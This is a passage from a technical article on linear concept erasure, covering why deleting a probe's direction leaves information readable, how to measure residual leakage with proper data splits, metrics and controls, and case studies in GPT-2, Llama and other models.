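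For any weights v, the squared separation of the score is

(v·δ)² / (vᵀΣv).

Without restrictions, v = Σ⁻¹δ makes this as large as possible and gives D². Under the condition v·w = 0, the best choice is

v = Σ⁻¹(δ − λw), with λ = (wᵀΣ⁻¹δ) / (wᵀΣ⁻¹w),

where the value of λ makes v perpendicular to w. Substituting this v gives the squared separation after deleting w:

D² − (wᵀΣ⁻¹δ)² / (wᵀΣ⁻¹w).

For Gaussian classes of equal size, the best refitted probe has accuracy Φ(d/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and d is the separation left after the direction is removed. In the example, with w = (1, 8), d² = 5 − 32.5²/256.25 = 0.88, so d = 0.94, as found above.

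The formula holds for every direction w, not only a classifier's. Setting w = δ makes the subtracted term equal to D², so no separation remains. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the subtracted term is smaller than D² for every w that is not parallel to δ. The share of D² that remains is sin²θ, where θ is the angle between w and δ after rescaling the activations so that the noise is equal in all directions. In ordinary coordinates, the angle between (1, 8) and (2, 1) is 56°, which is why much of δ's length remains after the deletion. After rescaling, the angle is 25°, so only 18% of the squared separation remains.

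A refitted probe can do far better than 68%. Let δ = (6, 0.2), with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The first coordinate alone classifies 99.87% of examples correctly, and the second alone 84%. The weights are 6/1 = 6 for the first and 0.2/0.01 = 20 for the second. The second coordinate gets the larger weight despite being the weaker signal, partly because its values are small and need a large weight to affect the score. Deleting w therefore removes mostly the second coordinate, and accuracy falls only from 99.92% for the full probe to 99.85% for a refitted one.

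If the coordinates vary independently, the fraction of D² that survives deleting w equals the variance of the coordinates' precisions (1/σᵢ²) divided by their mean square, with both weighted by each coordinate's share of D². This fraction is zero if every coordinate that carries the concept is equally noisy. It approaches 1 when a small share of the separation comes from coordinates that are much more precise than the others, as in the last example, where it is 88%.

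There is also a statistical way to see why w leaves a trace. For the logistic regression direction w = Σ⁻¹δ and any v perpendicular to it, the within-class covariance between the scores v·x and w·x is

vᵀΣw = v·δ.

So the class averages differ along v exactly when v·x is correlated with the probe's score, w·x. Directional ablation removes the part of x that points along w, but values along directions perpendicular to w can still be correlated with w·x. A refitted probe uses those values as a noisy substitute for the removed score.

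The accuracies in these examples assume Gaussian classes with the same covariance, a model that real activations follow only roughly. The conclusion that some of δ remains does not depend on this assumption.

### When a concept is stored twice

Networks often represent the same information in more than one place, and this redundancy may explain why some of it remains after a classifier's direction is removed. In Jiang's example, the activation is (y, y). The probe has w = (1, 0), so it uses only the first copy of y, and a refitted probe can read the second. Jiang describes a probe's direction as one linear decoder among many. But the example assumes this w, and whether training would produce it depends on the training method.

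When a classifier's input contains two perfect copies of a feature, its score depends only on the sum of their weights, w₁ + w₂. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) therefore give the same predictions and loss, so the loss alone doesn't determine which the classifier learns. The usual penalty on w₁² + w₂² favours equal weights, because they give the smallest sum of squares for a given w₁ + w₂. Without the penalty, gradient descent from zero also gives equal weights, because both receive the same update at every step. If the weights start at random values, their initial difference persists throughout training.

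A penalty on |w₁| + |w₂|, which people use to obtain probes with few nonzero weights, is the same for every way of splitting a positive sum into two nonnegative weights. An algorithm that adjusts one coordinate at a time may then put all the weight on the first copy and leave the second at zero, as in Jiang's example.

Equal weights cause no leak, because (1, 1) is parallel to δ. Deleting that direction subtracts the average of the two copies from each copy, which leaves y − y = 0. Noisy copies don't leak either if they are equally reliable. If the activation is (y + ε₁, y + ε₂), where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent noise with the same standard deviation, logistic regression gives the copies equal weight. Deleting w then cancels y, leaving (ε₁ − ε₂)/2 in the first coordinate and its negative in the second. Redundancy alone therefore doesn't produce a leak. Even with a hundred equally reliable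 copies and independent noise, one deletion would remove the concept from all of them.

A classifier's direction can leave information behind when a representation holds two copies of a concept and one is noisier than the other. Suppose the label y is ±1 with equal probability, and each copy is y plus independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. The difference between the class means lies along (1, 1), but the best linear probe weights each copy by the inverse of its noise variance, so its direction is (4, 1). This probe is right 98.7% of the time. Deleting its direction removes most of the cleaner copy but little of the noisier one, so a refitted probe is still right 77.2% of the time.

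Preprocessing can produce a leak even when both copies are perfect. Researchers often standardise activations before training a probe, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, and convert the weights back afterwards. Jiang points out that the conversion divides each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation, which inflates the weights of coordinates that hardly vary. For example, if the activation is (y, 0.1y), both coordinates equal y after standardising, and the probe weights them equally. The converted direction is then (1, 10), while δ points along (1, 0.1). Deleting (1, 10) leaves 98% of the length of δ, and since there is no noise, a refitted probe is still perfect. In a pretrained Mamba model, Jiang found a converted direction along which the activations varied no more, on average, than along a random one.

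Deleting a probe's direction can leave the concept readable even when the probe weights equal copies almost equally, if the copies have little enough noise. Suppose training returns the weights (1.1, 0.9) instead of (1, 1), perhaps because of chance differences in a finite sample. This direction is less than 6° from δ, and deleting it removes 90% of δ's length. If the noise in each copy has a standard deviation of 1, a refitted probe is right only 55.6% of the time, compared with 92.1% before the deletion. If the standard deviation is 0.05, a refitted probe is right 99.8% of the time.

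## How is the leakage that remains measured?

We calculated the accuracies in the last section from formulas, because we knew exactly how each class varied. With real activations, nobody knows the true mean difference δ or the within-class covariance Σ. Researchers have to use a limited set of examples to estimate which direction to delete, and another limited set to train a probe to detect any leftover information. Errors at either stage can make a removal look better or worse than it is.

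### The procedure

Residual leakage is how much better than a constant guess a new probe predicts the concept after a removal. Measuring it takes five steps:

1. Divide the labelled examples into a fitting set, a training set and a test set. Keep related examples together, so that no patient, question or document contributes to more than one set.
2. Fit the eraser on the fitting set alone, then apply it unchanged to the other two sets.
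3. Train a new probe from scratch on the erased training set. Choose its settings, such as the strength of the penalty on large weights, using examples from this set too.
4. Score the probe on the erased test set.
5. Compare the score with that of the best constant prediction, and with that of a probe trained the same way on activations that no eraser has changed.

Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, used this design to study seven traits, such as sycophancy and humour, in three Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each model and trait they had 200 activations, half from answers to an instruction that asked for the trait and half from answers to an opposing instruction. They used 120 to fit the eraser, 40 to train a new probe and 40 to test it, then rotated these roles five times. With no question shared between the sets, a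 probe on the original activations was right 89.3% of the time, and a new probe after LEACE 66.3%.

The probe must also read the same vector that the eraser changed, which Jiang found easy to get wrong. The standard software for Pythia returns the last layer's activations after a final normalisation step, but an ablation usually changes them before that step. In Mamba models, one of the vectors that a block returns is from one block earlier. It differs from the correct one by 31% of its length in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end.

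### Why the eraser and the probe need separate data

Suppose activations have 4,096 coordinates that vary independently with variance 1 within each class, and the difference δ between the class means has length 2. The best probe is then right Φ(1) ≈ 84% of the time. We estimate δ from 5,000 examples of each class and remove the estimated direction from the activations.

The average of 5,000 values with a variance of 1 has a variance of 1/5,000. The estimated difference uses two such averages, so its error in each coordinate has a variance of 2/5,000 = 0.0004. That is tiny, but it adds up over 4,096 coordinates:

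squared length of the error = 4,096 × 0.0004 = 1.64,

so the error has a length of about 1.28. It points in a random direction, which in this many dimensions is almost perpendicular to δ. The estimate is then the long side of a right-angled triangle, with length √(4 + 1.64) = 2.37, and the sine of its angle to δ is 1.28/2.37 = 0.54. Deleting the estimate leaves 0.54 × 2 = 1.08 of the true difference. An ideal probe, one that knew where this remainder pointed, would still be right Φ(0.54) = 70% of the time.

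After the deletion, the class averages coincide on the fitting set, and the leak exists only on new examples. Collecting more data shrinks the leak slowly, and with 50,000 examples per class, the ideal probe would still reach 58% accuracy.

He and colleagues give the general rule. If we rescale the activations so that the noise is equal in all directions, the squared length of what remains is about

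(d − 1) / (n·p(1 − p))

for d dimensions and n examples, of which a share p are positive. This assumes that δ is much longer than the error. (In the example above it is not, which is why 1.08 remains and not 1.28.) When positives are rare, n·p(1 − p) is close to the number of positives, so a large dataset doesn't help if it contains few of them.

He and colleagues encountered this with their chest X-rays. They built a variant of LEACE that makes the average embeddings with and without a chest tube equal within each diagnosis. For patients without a collapsed lung, they fitted it on only about 100 images with a tube, and the embeddings had 768 dimensions. On new patients from this group, a logistic regression probe detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.651. When they fitted and tested the eraser on the same embeddings, the AUROC was 0.502, so most of the leak came from estimation error.

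Detecting the leak requires training the probe on data that was not used to fit the eraser, as well as testing it on new examples. As noted earlier, a logistic probe trained on the fitting set learns only a constant, so it misses the leak on the test set too. On photographs of faces erased with LEACE, He and colleagues found that linear probes with separate training data reached an AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554 on new examples, depending on the image model, compared with exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure* (2026) also reports 58.5% to 59.8% accuracy on held-out data after LEACE.

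Fitting the eraser on all the data before splitting it can push a probe's test accuracy below chance. Suppose the eraser is fitted on 10,000 examples per class, and a probe is then trained on half of them and tested on the other half. The eraser makes the class averages equal over the whole dataset, so any difference between them in the training half is matched by an equal and opposite difference in the test half. With 4,096 dimensions, these differences have a length of about 0.9, and a probe that uses the training half's mean difference is right only 33% of the time on the test half. Someone who checks only for accuracy above 50% might mistake this for thorough removal. *MANCE* (2026), which proposes a nonlinear eraser, ranks results by how far a new probe's accuracy is from chance, so it treats 33% and 67% as equally bad.

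Razdan and Balamurugan's 66.3% comes from LEACE fitted on 120 examples in spaces of 1,536 to 4,096 dimensions. With so few examples for that many dimensions, estimation error alone could leave a sizeable leak, so the result is weak evidence of how LEACE performs with plenty of data.

### What each metric shows and hides

The same leak can look large or small depending on the metric. This table shows the ideal probe's results in the 4,096-dimensional example, before and after deleting the estimate of δ. For each metric, the last column gives the share of the probe's advantage over a constant guess that remains after the deletion.

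| Metric | Before | After | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 70.5% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.921 | 0.777 | 66% |
| Reduction in cross-entropy | 0.49 bits | 0.18 bits | 38% |
| Length of the mean difference | 2 | 1.08 | 54% |

**Accuracy** is the easiest metric to understand, but it should be compared with the share of the larger class, which may not be 50%. In the three datasets of *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), always guessing the more common label is right 53.7%, 50.1% and 63.1% of the time. On the third, a new classifier with 63.8% accuracy has learned almost nothing, because it beats that guess by only 0.7 percentage points.

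Accuracy can also miss a leak when one class is much larger. Suppose 90% of examples are positive and the class averages of a score are one standard deviation apart. The most accurate rule predicts "negative" only for very low scores and is right 90.1% of the time, compared with 90% for always guessing "positive". Yet a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one 76% of the time.

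**Balanced accuracy** is the average of the accuracies in the two classes. A constant guess scores 50% however common each class is. In Jiang's experiment on counting open brackets in Python code, where some counts were rare, balanced and ordinary accuracy differed by as much as 55 points. But balanced accuracy still depends on the threshold. In the example with 90% positives, the threshold with the highest ordinary accuracy gives a balanced accuracy of only 52%, while one halfway between the class averages gives 69%. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the rarer class more weight when they train the probe.

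**AUROC** needs no threshold and doesn't depend on how common the classes are, so it works well for comparing concepts of different frequency. He et al. warn that a probe with an overall AUROC of 0.5 can still separate the classes within subgroups. As shown earlier, both accuracy and AUROC can be above chance for some linear score even when the class averages are equal.

**Reduction in cross-entropy** is the metric closest to the definition of linear guardedness. Predictive V-information is the largest reduction that a chosen type of predictor, V, can achieve. If the cross-entropy is calculated with natural logarithms, dividing the reduction by 0.693 converts it to bits. A balanced binary label has 1 bit of uncertainty, so a reduction of 0.18 bits means that the best linear probe removes 18% of it.

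A trained probe is not the best possible one, and cross-entropy penalizes overconfidence. A probe that is right 70% of the time but always assigns 99% probability to its answer has an average loss of 2 bits, twice that of a constant guess. If it assigned 70% instead, its loss would be 0.88 bits, 0.12 below the constant guess. A test loss above that of the constant guess may therefore mean only that the probe's scores are too large, not that no information is left. We can correct the scores by fitting a rescaling on examples outside the test set.

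**The length of the remaining mean difference** can be computed without a probe, and it directly measures the quantity that the LEACE theorem requires to be zero. However, as an earlier section showed, a short difference can still be easy to read if there is little noise along it. Sampling error also inflates the measured length. With 1,000 test examples per class and 4,096 dimensions, it would be about 2.9 even if the true difference were zero, which is longer than the δ we started with.

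A simple correction is to measure the mean difference separately on two halves of the test set and take the dot product of the two results. Because the errors in the two halves are independent, the expected value of this dot product is the true squared length. In the example, the estimate would average 1.16, the square of 1.08, with a standard deviation of about 0.27. It would average zero if no difference remained.

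### How a weak probe hides a leak

The ideal probe in these calculations knows which direction to use, but a real one has to learn it. Suppose the remaining difference has length r, and a new probe uses the mean difference of its own training set, with an error of length e. Its expected accuracy is about

Φ(r² / (2√(r² + e²))).

With r = 1.08, a trained probe would be right 64% of the time with 5,000 training examples per class, 56% with 500, and 51% with 20. The leak is the same in each case, and an ideal probe would be right 70% of the time. Razdan and Balamurugan's study used 40 training examples, which would be far too few to find a leak like this one, though a leak concentrated in a few high-variance directions would be easier to find.

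Strong regularisation can also hide a leak. Most probes penalise large weights, which helps when examples are scarce but hides information that a probe can read only with large weights. The clearest case is an edit that shrinks activations without deleting any direction, such as the one named in the title of Razdan and Balamurugan's paper.

A conceptor is a matrix C computed from the covariance of activations that show a trait, and its complement, I − C, shrinks activations most along the directions in which these vary most. If the variance along a direction is λ, the complement multiplies that component by

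1 / (1 + α²λ),

where α is a setting called the aperture. This factor is never zero for a finite α, so the edit can be undone. Write the edited activation as x′ = m + A(x − m), where A is the invertible matrix that does the shrinking and m is the centre. Razdan and Balamurugan prove that every score w·x + b on the original activations equals a score on the edited ones with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw and a suitable offset. In one dimension this is obvious: if x′ = x/100, then multiplying the weight by 100 restores the score. The edit therefore removes no linear information, whatever it does to the model's behaviour.

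The new probes gave the same result, with a balanced accuracy of 89.3% and an AUROC of 0.928 both before and after the edit. This was an easy test because the edit was small. At the chosen aperture, its average squared size was only 0.09% of the activations' variance.

Strongly shrinking a coordinate can make a concept seem to be gone when it is still readable. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, and we train logistic regression on 40 examples with a common penalty, half the squared weight added to the total loss. The learned weight is 2.65 and the average cross-entropy loss is 0.07. If we shrink the coordinate to ±0.01, the same predictions would need a weight of 265, with a penalty of about 35,000, whereas predicting 0.5 every time gives a total loss of only 28. Training instead produces a weight of 0.2 and an average loss of 0.692, almost the same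 as the 0.693 from always predicting 0.5, so the concept seems to be gone when measured by cross-entropy. Accuracy is still 100% here because even a tiny score counts as correct if it has the right sign, but accuracy would fall too if hundreds of other coordinates contained noise.

Probes can disagree about how much information remains, so an audit should try several penalty strengths, including very weak ones, and choose among them using examples outside the test set. *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure* reports an extreme disagreement. After LEACE was applied to features from an image network, a linear probe trained on them by gradient descent was right about 51% of the time. Ridge regression, which penalises squared weights and finds the best ones by a direct formula, reached 83% to 96% on the same features. It reached this accuracy only when both the eraser's fit and the regression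 used single-precision arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. With every other precision tried, the regression also fell to about 51%. The paper attributes the difference to rounding error, and recommends fitting erasers in double precision and checking them with a direct-formula probe.

Standardising the activations before training also helps. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation turns ±0.01 back into ±1, so the penalty no longer matters much. This is enough for measuring leakage, because the probe can stay in standardised coordinates.

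Deleting the direction that such a probe found may hardly change the activations, because converting the weights back to raw coordinates favours coordinates that barely vary, as the last section explained. We then learn little about the concept from the result. Jiang suggests comparing the variance along the converted direction with the variance along random ones. Most of the directions in that study had tens of times the variance of a random direction. Jiang disregards single-direction results when the ratio is below three, which rules out the direction from the pretrained Mamba model mentioned earlier.

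### Controls

An eraser that sets every activation to zero leaves no leakage, so a low leakage score alone doesn't show that a removal was selective. One control deletes as many random directions as the eraser did and refits the probe. In Razdan and Balamurugan's study, the probe's balanced accuracy was 89.3% after deleting one random direction and 89.1% after deleting twenty. It was 66.3% after LEACE, which removes one direction, so the loss of a dimension can't explain the drop.

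Edits that remove the same number of directions can still change the activations by different amounts. The average squared size of LEACE's edits was nearly four times that of deleting one random direction, because activations vary little along most directions. Jiang therefore also used random directions along which the activations' variation was within 20% of that along the probe's direction.

Another control fits the same eraser to shuffled labels, so any effect it has comes from the fitting procedure and not from the concept. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, used this control on AION-1, a model trained on data from astronomical surveys. They edited the output of the model's first block to erase how spread out a galaxy's light is. Because this quantity is continuous, they scored probes by R², the share of its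 variance that a probe predicts. A refitted probe's R² fell from 0.903 to 0. At the end of the model's encoder, the R² for redshift, which indicates a galaxy's distance, fell by 0.054, compared with 0.011 for the eraser fitted to shuffled labels. About a fifth of the drop would thus have occurred with meaningless labels.

Shuffling the labels of the probe's training set shows how far above chance a probe can score by luck. He and colleagues repeated this many times and took the score that only 2.5% of the shuffled runs exceeded. This was an AUROC of 0.578 for the X-rays, among patients with the same diagnosis, and 0.523 for the photographs of faces. By this standard, an AUROC of 0.55 would be evidence of a leak in the faces but not in the X-rays, where the rarest group was very small.

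*MANCE* also trains probes, before and after the edit, for a control concept that the eraser should leave alone. It compares erasers only at settings where the loss in accuracy on this concept stays below a fixed limit. Some erasers exceed the limit at every setting on some datasets, and their average leakage excludes those datasets. *MANCE* therefore reports how many datasets each average covers, since a low average over a few datasets is weaker evidence than the same average over all of them.

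### A probe at chance

If a probe beats chance on new data by more than luck would explain, the information is still there, no matter how we found the probe. A probe that scores at chance is much weaker evidence that the information is gone, because a better probe or more data might have succeeded.

The size of the test set limits how small a leak we can detect. With 40 test examples, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the true accuracy could be 65%. With 1,000 examples, the margin is 3 points. The training set also limits what we can detect, as we saw with the probe that reached 51% where 70% was possible. We can measure this second limit by adding a known mean difference between the classes to the erased activations and increasing it until the probe detects it. If the probe only detects separations of at least half a standard deviation, its failure on the real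 data is evidence against leaks of that size or more, but not against smaller ones.

If a linear probe scores at chance after training with enough data and a suitable range of penalties, that is good evidence that linear classifiers of its kind can't make much use of the remaining information on examples from the same source. The result doesn't establish linear guardedness for that source, and it doesn't test nonlinear classifiers.

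It also doesn't rule out leaks within subgroups. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) selects its edits by how well a linear probe predicts the concept over all examples, then trains separate linear probes on each task class. Low leakage overall did not generally mean low leakage within the classes. Similarly, in the chest X-rays, a logistic regression probe detected the tube after LEACE with an AUROC of about 0.6 on new patients with the same diagnosis.

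## How much is left after one classifier direction is removed?

In language models, a refitted probe usually keeps most of its accuracy after researchers delete the first probe's direction. Jiang saw the same result in smaller sequence models. In at least one apparent exception, a single deletion seems to have removed a feature of word embeddings. The evidence is limited. The papers that introduced INLP and R-LACE appeared at peer-reviewed conferences in 2020 and 2022, but the single-deletion results described here come from two forum posts and a few preprints, some of which report only training scores or use very few examples.

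### Gender in GPT-2

Ravfogel's comment about INLP, discussed earlier, was a reply to an experiment that another researcher had posted on the forum LessWrong. The experimenter recorded activations between layers 23 and 24 of a 48-layer GPT-2 for sentences about men and sentences about women. A linear probe told them apart with 95% accuracy. The experimenter then replaced every activation's component along the probe's direction with the median value and refitted the probe, which was still 90% accurate. Using the median instead of zero makes no difference to a refitted probe, because its offset can absorb any constant.

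Accuracy fell from 95% to 90% after the deletion. If a constant guess is right half the time, 40 of the original 45 points of advantage over guessing survived. The small drop in accuracy understates the damage, because accuracy changes slowly with class separation near the top of its range. If the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, 95% accuracy means that they are 3.3 standard deviations apart along the best direction, and 90% means 2.6, so only 61% of the squared separation was left.

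The experimenter also ran R-LACE, restricted to a single direction, and this time the refitted probe's accuracy fell to about 50%. Both methods deleted one dimension, so the different results came entirely from the choice of direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.6, or an angle of 53°. If we treat R-LACE's direction as an approximation of the direction of the mean difference δ, deleting the classifier's direction left about 80% of δ's length.

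According to the post's corrected explanation, the classifier finds a direction along which the two groups are cleanly separated but close together, while R-LACE finds one along which they are far apart but the activations also vary a lot for other reasons. This fits the formula w = Σ⁻¹δ, which gives noisy coordinates less weight. The post first had the explanation backwards because its author had swapped the titles of two plots.

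Ravfogel wrote that the observation had also surprised INLP's inventors. He attributed it to the logistic loss rather than to anything specific to GPT-2. Another criticism of INLP is that the subspace it finds may not be the one that generated the data. Ravfogel accepted that such cases exist but saw no direct connection between them and the leftover information.

The experimenter got the same result for left-wing versus right-wing politics, and similar results with GPT-Neo-125M, another small language model. Penalizing large weights made no difference. In GPT-Neo, though, deleting R-LACE's direction damaged the model's writing on every subject, so the direction carried information about much more than gender.

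### The best classifier and the worst eraser

In 2023, participants in a summer research programme compared several ways of finding a direction in Llama-2-7b-chat. Their data were pairs of sentences, one describing a more pleasant situation than the other. They inserted each sentence into a prompt about the amount of happiness in the scenario, standardised the activations at each layer, and classified the difference between the two activations in a pair. They used half of the roughly 13,700 training examples to find the directions and the other half to train new probes after each deletion, with about 4,800 more examples for testing.

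Logistic regression classified best, at about 83%. Subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the activation for "Love" gave a direction that needed no training data and reached about 78%. Random directions averaged about 60%. At layer 15, most of the directions were similar to one another, but the logistic regression direction was unlike all the others.

The ranking changed when the researchers deleted the directions and refitted the probe. Deleting the logistic regression direction gave results indistinguishable from deleting nothing. Deleting the difference between the class means worked about as well as LEACE. The first principal component of the differences within pairs (the direction along which those differences vary most) was the only other direction that did well.

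The "Love" minus "Hate" direction did no better than logistic regression at removal, even though it resembled the more successful directions and classified well. The researchers concluded that small errors in a direction impair removal but not classification.

The new probe's accuracy also depended on which data they trained it on. After either class-mean deletion or LEACE, it was about 50% when they trained the probe on the half of the data that had supplied the class means, but better than chance when they trained it on the other half. They described this as the removal overfitting its own training data. Llama-2-7b's activations have 4,096 coordinates, and they computed the class means from fewer than 7,000 pairs, so we should expect some leakage from estimation error alone. Deleting the logistic regression direction failed in a different way, since it had no visible effect on accuracy.

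The researchers suggested that logistic regression had picked up spurious correlations, which help to classify this dataset but have little to do with pleasantness. Noise cancellation would produce the same result, and their measurements don't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Correct and incorrect answers in five models

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, studied whether a model's activations reveal that an answer is wrong. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one for each. They used the activations at the last token of each answer. Their usual test kept all the answers to a question on the same side of the train-test split.

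The table gives the AUROC for five models before any deletion, after R-LACE, and after 32 rounds of INLP.

| Model | Before | After R-LACE | After 32 rounds of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.766 | 0.482 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.792 | 0.505 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.941 | 0.479 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.918 | 0.498 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.908 | 0.505 | 0.75 |

If the last column is comparable with the first, between 30% and 61% of the advantage over 0.5 remained after 32 deletions. The only published value for a single deletion comes from GPT-2, where the training AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.94. Cho and colleagues report that this was the largest drop from any single round.

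The drop from 1.00 to 0.94 is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-2 has 768 coordinates, and the study used between 640 and 1,280 examples per dataset. With fewer than about two examples per coordinate, a flat boundary can separate almost any labelling of the examples, including a random one. A training AUROC of 1.00 is therefore little evidence that the probe detects correctness, and the same kind of probe scored only 0.766 on new questions. The effect of one deletion on that score is unknown. The R-LACE column may also overstate how much was erased, because the study ran its intervention tests on each dataset's training partition, and an eraser that shares data with the probe can look more thorough than it is.

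Even so, the gap between the last two columns is large. The number of deletions a method needs doesn't show how many dimensions a concept occupies, though it is common to infer that a concept needing many deletions must occupy many dimensions, an inference also considered in the write-up of the GPT-2 experiment. In the earlier example with x = (y + f, f), truth shifts the activations along a single direction, yet it stays readable after the classifier's direction is removed. Cho and colleagues reject the matching inference for R-LACE, that a concept removed by one deletion must occupy one dimension. They point out that one well-chosen deletion is enough in theory for any binary concept, so its success can't distinguish a mechanism with one dimension from one with eight.

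### Fifty-five kinds of harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single direction represents each of 55 kinds of harmful request, such as employment scams, data theft and racial hate. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated the test in Qwen2-7B-Instruct. For each category, they trained a probe on the outputs of the model's attention layers to distinguish 10 harmful prompts from 10 ordinary ones. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data. After deleting each probe's direction, they trained a new probe with the same settings, and its accuracy was again high across layers and categories.

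The new probes' success shows that the first probe's direction was the wrong one to delete, but not whether deleting another single direction would have worked. Shah and colleagues suggest from this result that each category may have a nonlinear representation, but that doesn't follow, because the new probes were also linear.

The experiment covers many categories, but each probe used only 20 prompts. Every token supplied an activation, so there were more examples than prompts, but tokens from the same prompt are far from independent. The held-out tenth of the data is about two prompts' worth of text. The harmful and ordinary prompts also came from different datasets, so they must differ in topic and style as well as in harm. On new datasets, a combination of the original probes averaged only 65%.

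The weight vectors also suggest that the probes were reading something general. In almost every layer of Llama, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the 55 vectors. After the deletions, the new vectors again shared one main direction, which accounted for at least 84%. Probes for tax planning and for weapons would be unlikely to have such similar weight vectors if each were detecting its own subject. They may have been detecting harmfulness, or simply the difference between the two sources of prompts. In either case, at least two directions seem to have worked well for reading it.

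### An apparent exception: "a" and "an"

A commenter on the GPT-2 post suspected that gender survives deletion because it has so many connotations that models may store it redundantly. The commenter suggested trying a feature that a model needs for only one two-way choice. One example is whether the next word begins with a vowel sound, which determines whether to use "a" or "an".

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, looked for this feature in three models' token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer). They trained a logistic regression probe on about 9,000 to 10,000 tokens per model whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on exceptions, such as "hour" and "university", where a probe that relied on spelling would be wrong. They then deleted the probe's direction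 from all the embeddings, trained a second probe on the same tokens, and tested it on the same exceptions. The cross-validation scores in the table come from training on part of the ordinary tokens and testing on the rest.

| Model | Cross-validation, before | Cross-validation, after | Exceptions, before | Exceptions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.89% | 40.82% | 100% | 73.2% |
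| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.85% | 38.31% | 95.1% | 61.0% |
| Gemma-3-1b | 99.93% | 51.74% | 98.0% | 42.0% |

A small neural network, which can find curved boundaries, also scored near chance on the ablated embeddings. Kim and Lee conclude that the feature occupies a single dimension.

Two of the cross-validation scores, 38% and 41%, are oddly low, since always guessing the larger of the two classes would be right at least half the time. One possible cause of the low scores is that the deleted direction came from the same tokens that Kim and Lee then split for cross-validation. As we saw with mean differences, fitting an eraser before splitting the data can push a probe below chance. A probe that gives the rarer class extra weight could also score this low without any signal.

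Sharing the data can hide a leak caused by estimation error, but not one caused by w and δ pointing in different directions. If they did, the class averages would still differ on the fitting data after w is removed, and the second probe could use that difference. The large drop in accuracy from 99.9% is therefore good evidence that, for these tokens, the classifier's direction was close to the one that erases the feature.

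It's harder to tell how much information remains for new words. Neither probe was fitted on the exceptions, but there are only 41 of them for Llama and Qwen and 50 for Gemma. Llama's 73.2% is 30 correct out of 41, which might reflect leftover information or a probe that mostly gives one answer on a list where that answer is usually right. Testing on a few hundred ordinary words kept out of both fits would show which.

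The result also concerns vectors that the model looks up before processing any context. The other experiments used activations from later in the network, where a model has combined information from many words and may have spread a concept across more directions.

### Concepts with more than two values

Removing one direction is generally not enough when a label has more than two values. With k classes, the class averages can differ along up to k − 1 independent directions, and a deletion has to remove all of them before every linear probe fails. With 11 languages, that could mean removing 10 directions.

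*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that language remained readable even after whole subspaces were removed. It estimated language-related subspaces from translations of mathematics problems in one dataset, MATH, and deleted them from activations for another, MGSM. A probe trained before the deletion lost varying amounts of accuracy, but one trained afterwards identified the language more than 99.7% of the time at every depth, strength and number of deleted dimensions tested. The subspaces came from a different dataset and not from a language classifier, so the result doesn't establish how much information would remain after deleting a classifier's directions. It does show how much the accuracy of an old probe and a new one can differ. *Beyond Accuracy* also found that deleting subspaces fitted without language labels disrupted the old probe, so the disruption was not specific to language.

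*Reason to Rote* (2025) used INLP to remove the identity of the "bridge entity", the unstated link between the two steps of a question, and needed at most three rounds to bring a linear classifier's accuracy below 10%. Those few rounds may still have removed many directions, because a classifier for many entities has a separate weight vector for each one, and each round of INLP deletes all of them. The study also chose the 10% threshold, and chance accuracy with many entities could be well below it.

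### What makes a leak larger or smaller

The angle between the classifier's direction and δ varies widely between studies. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examined 150 probes, one for each of 25 tasks at three layers in two models. It compared each probe's weights with its activation pattern, the covariance of each activation coordinate with the probe's score. The pattern and δ pointed in almost the same direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99. The weights pointed in a very different direction from both, with a median cosine similarity to the pattern of 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

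Under the formula w = Σ⁻¹δ, the pattern should match the mean difference δ even when the weights w don't. At cosine similarities of 0.30 and 0.23 between the weights and δ, removing the weights' direction would leave about 95% and 97% of δ's length. The study did not test this removal, so these figures are predictions, and they don't show how accurate a refitted probe would be.

In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), which compares reasoning with memorisation, the two directions were much closer. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.85 over 28 layers, and from about layer 18 each separated the classes perfectly on its own. The paper cites this agreement as evidence that the separation is low-dimensional. But at a similarity of 0.85, removing the classifier's direction would still leave 53% of δ's length. With classes this easy to separate, that could be enough for a refitted probe to tell them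 apart, though the paper doesn't report one.

The leak therefore depends as much on how well the classes separate at the start as on the angle. In the Gaussian model, if a deletion leaves half of the squared separation, a probe that began at 75% accuracy would fall to 68%, losing more than a quarter of its advantage over chance. A probe that began at 99.9% would fall only to 98.6%. Concepts that a probe can classify almost perfectly are the hardest to make unreadable with an imprecise deletion, and researchers are also most likely to trust the probe directions for these concepts.

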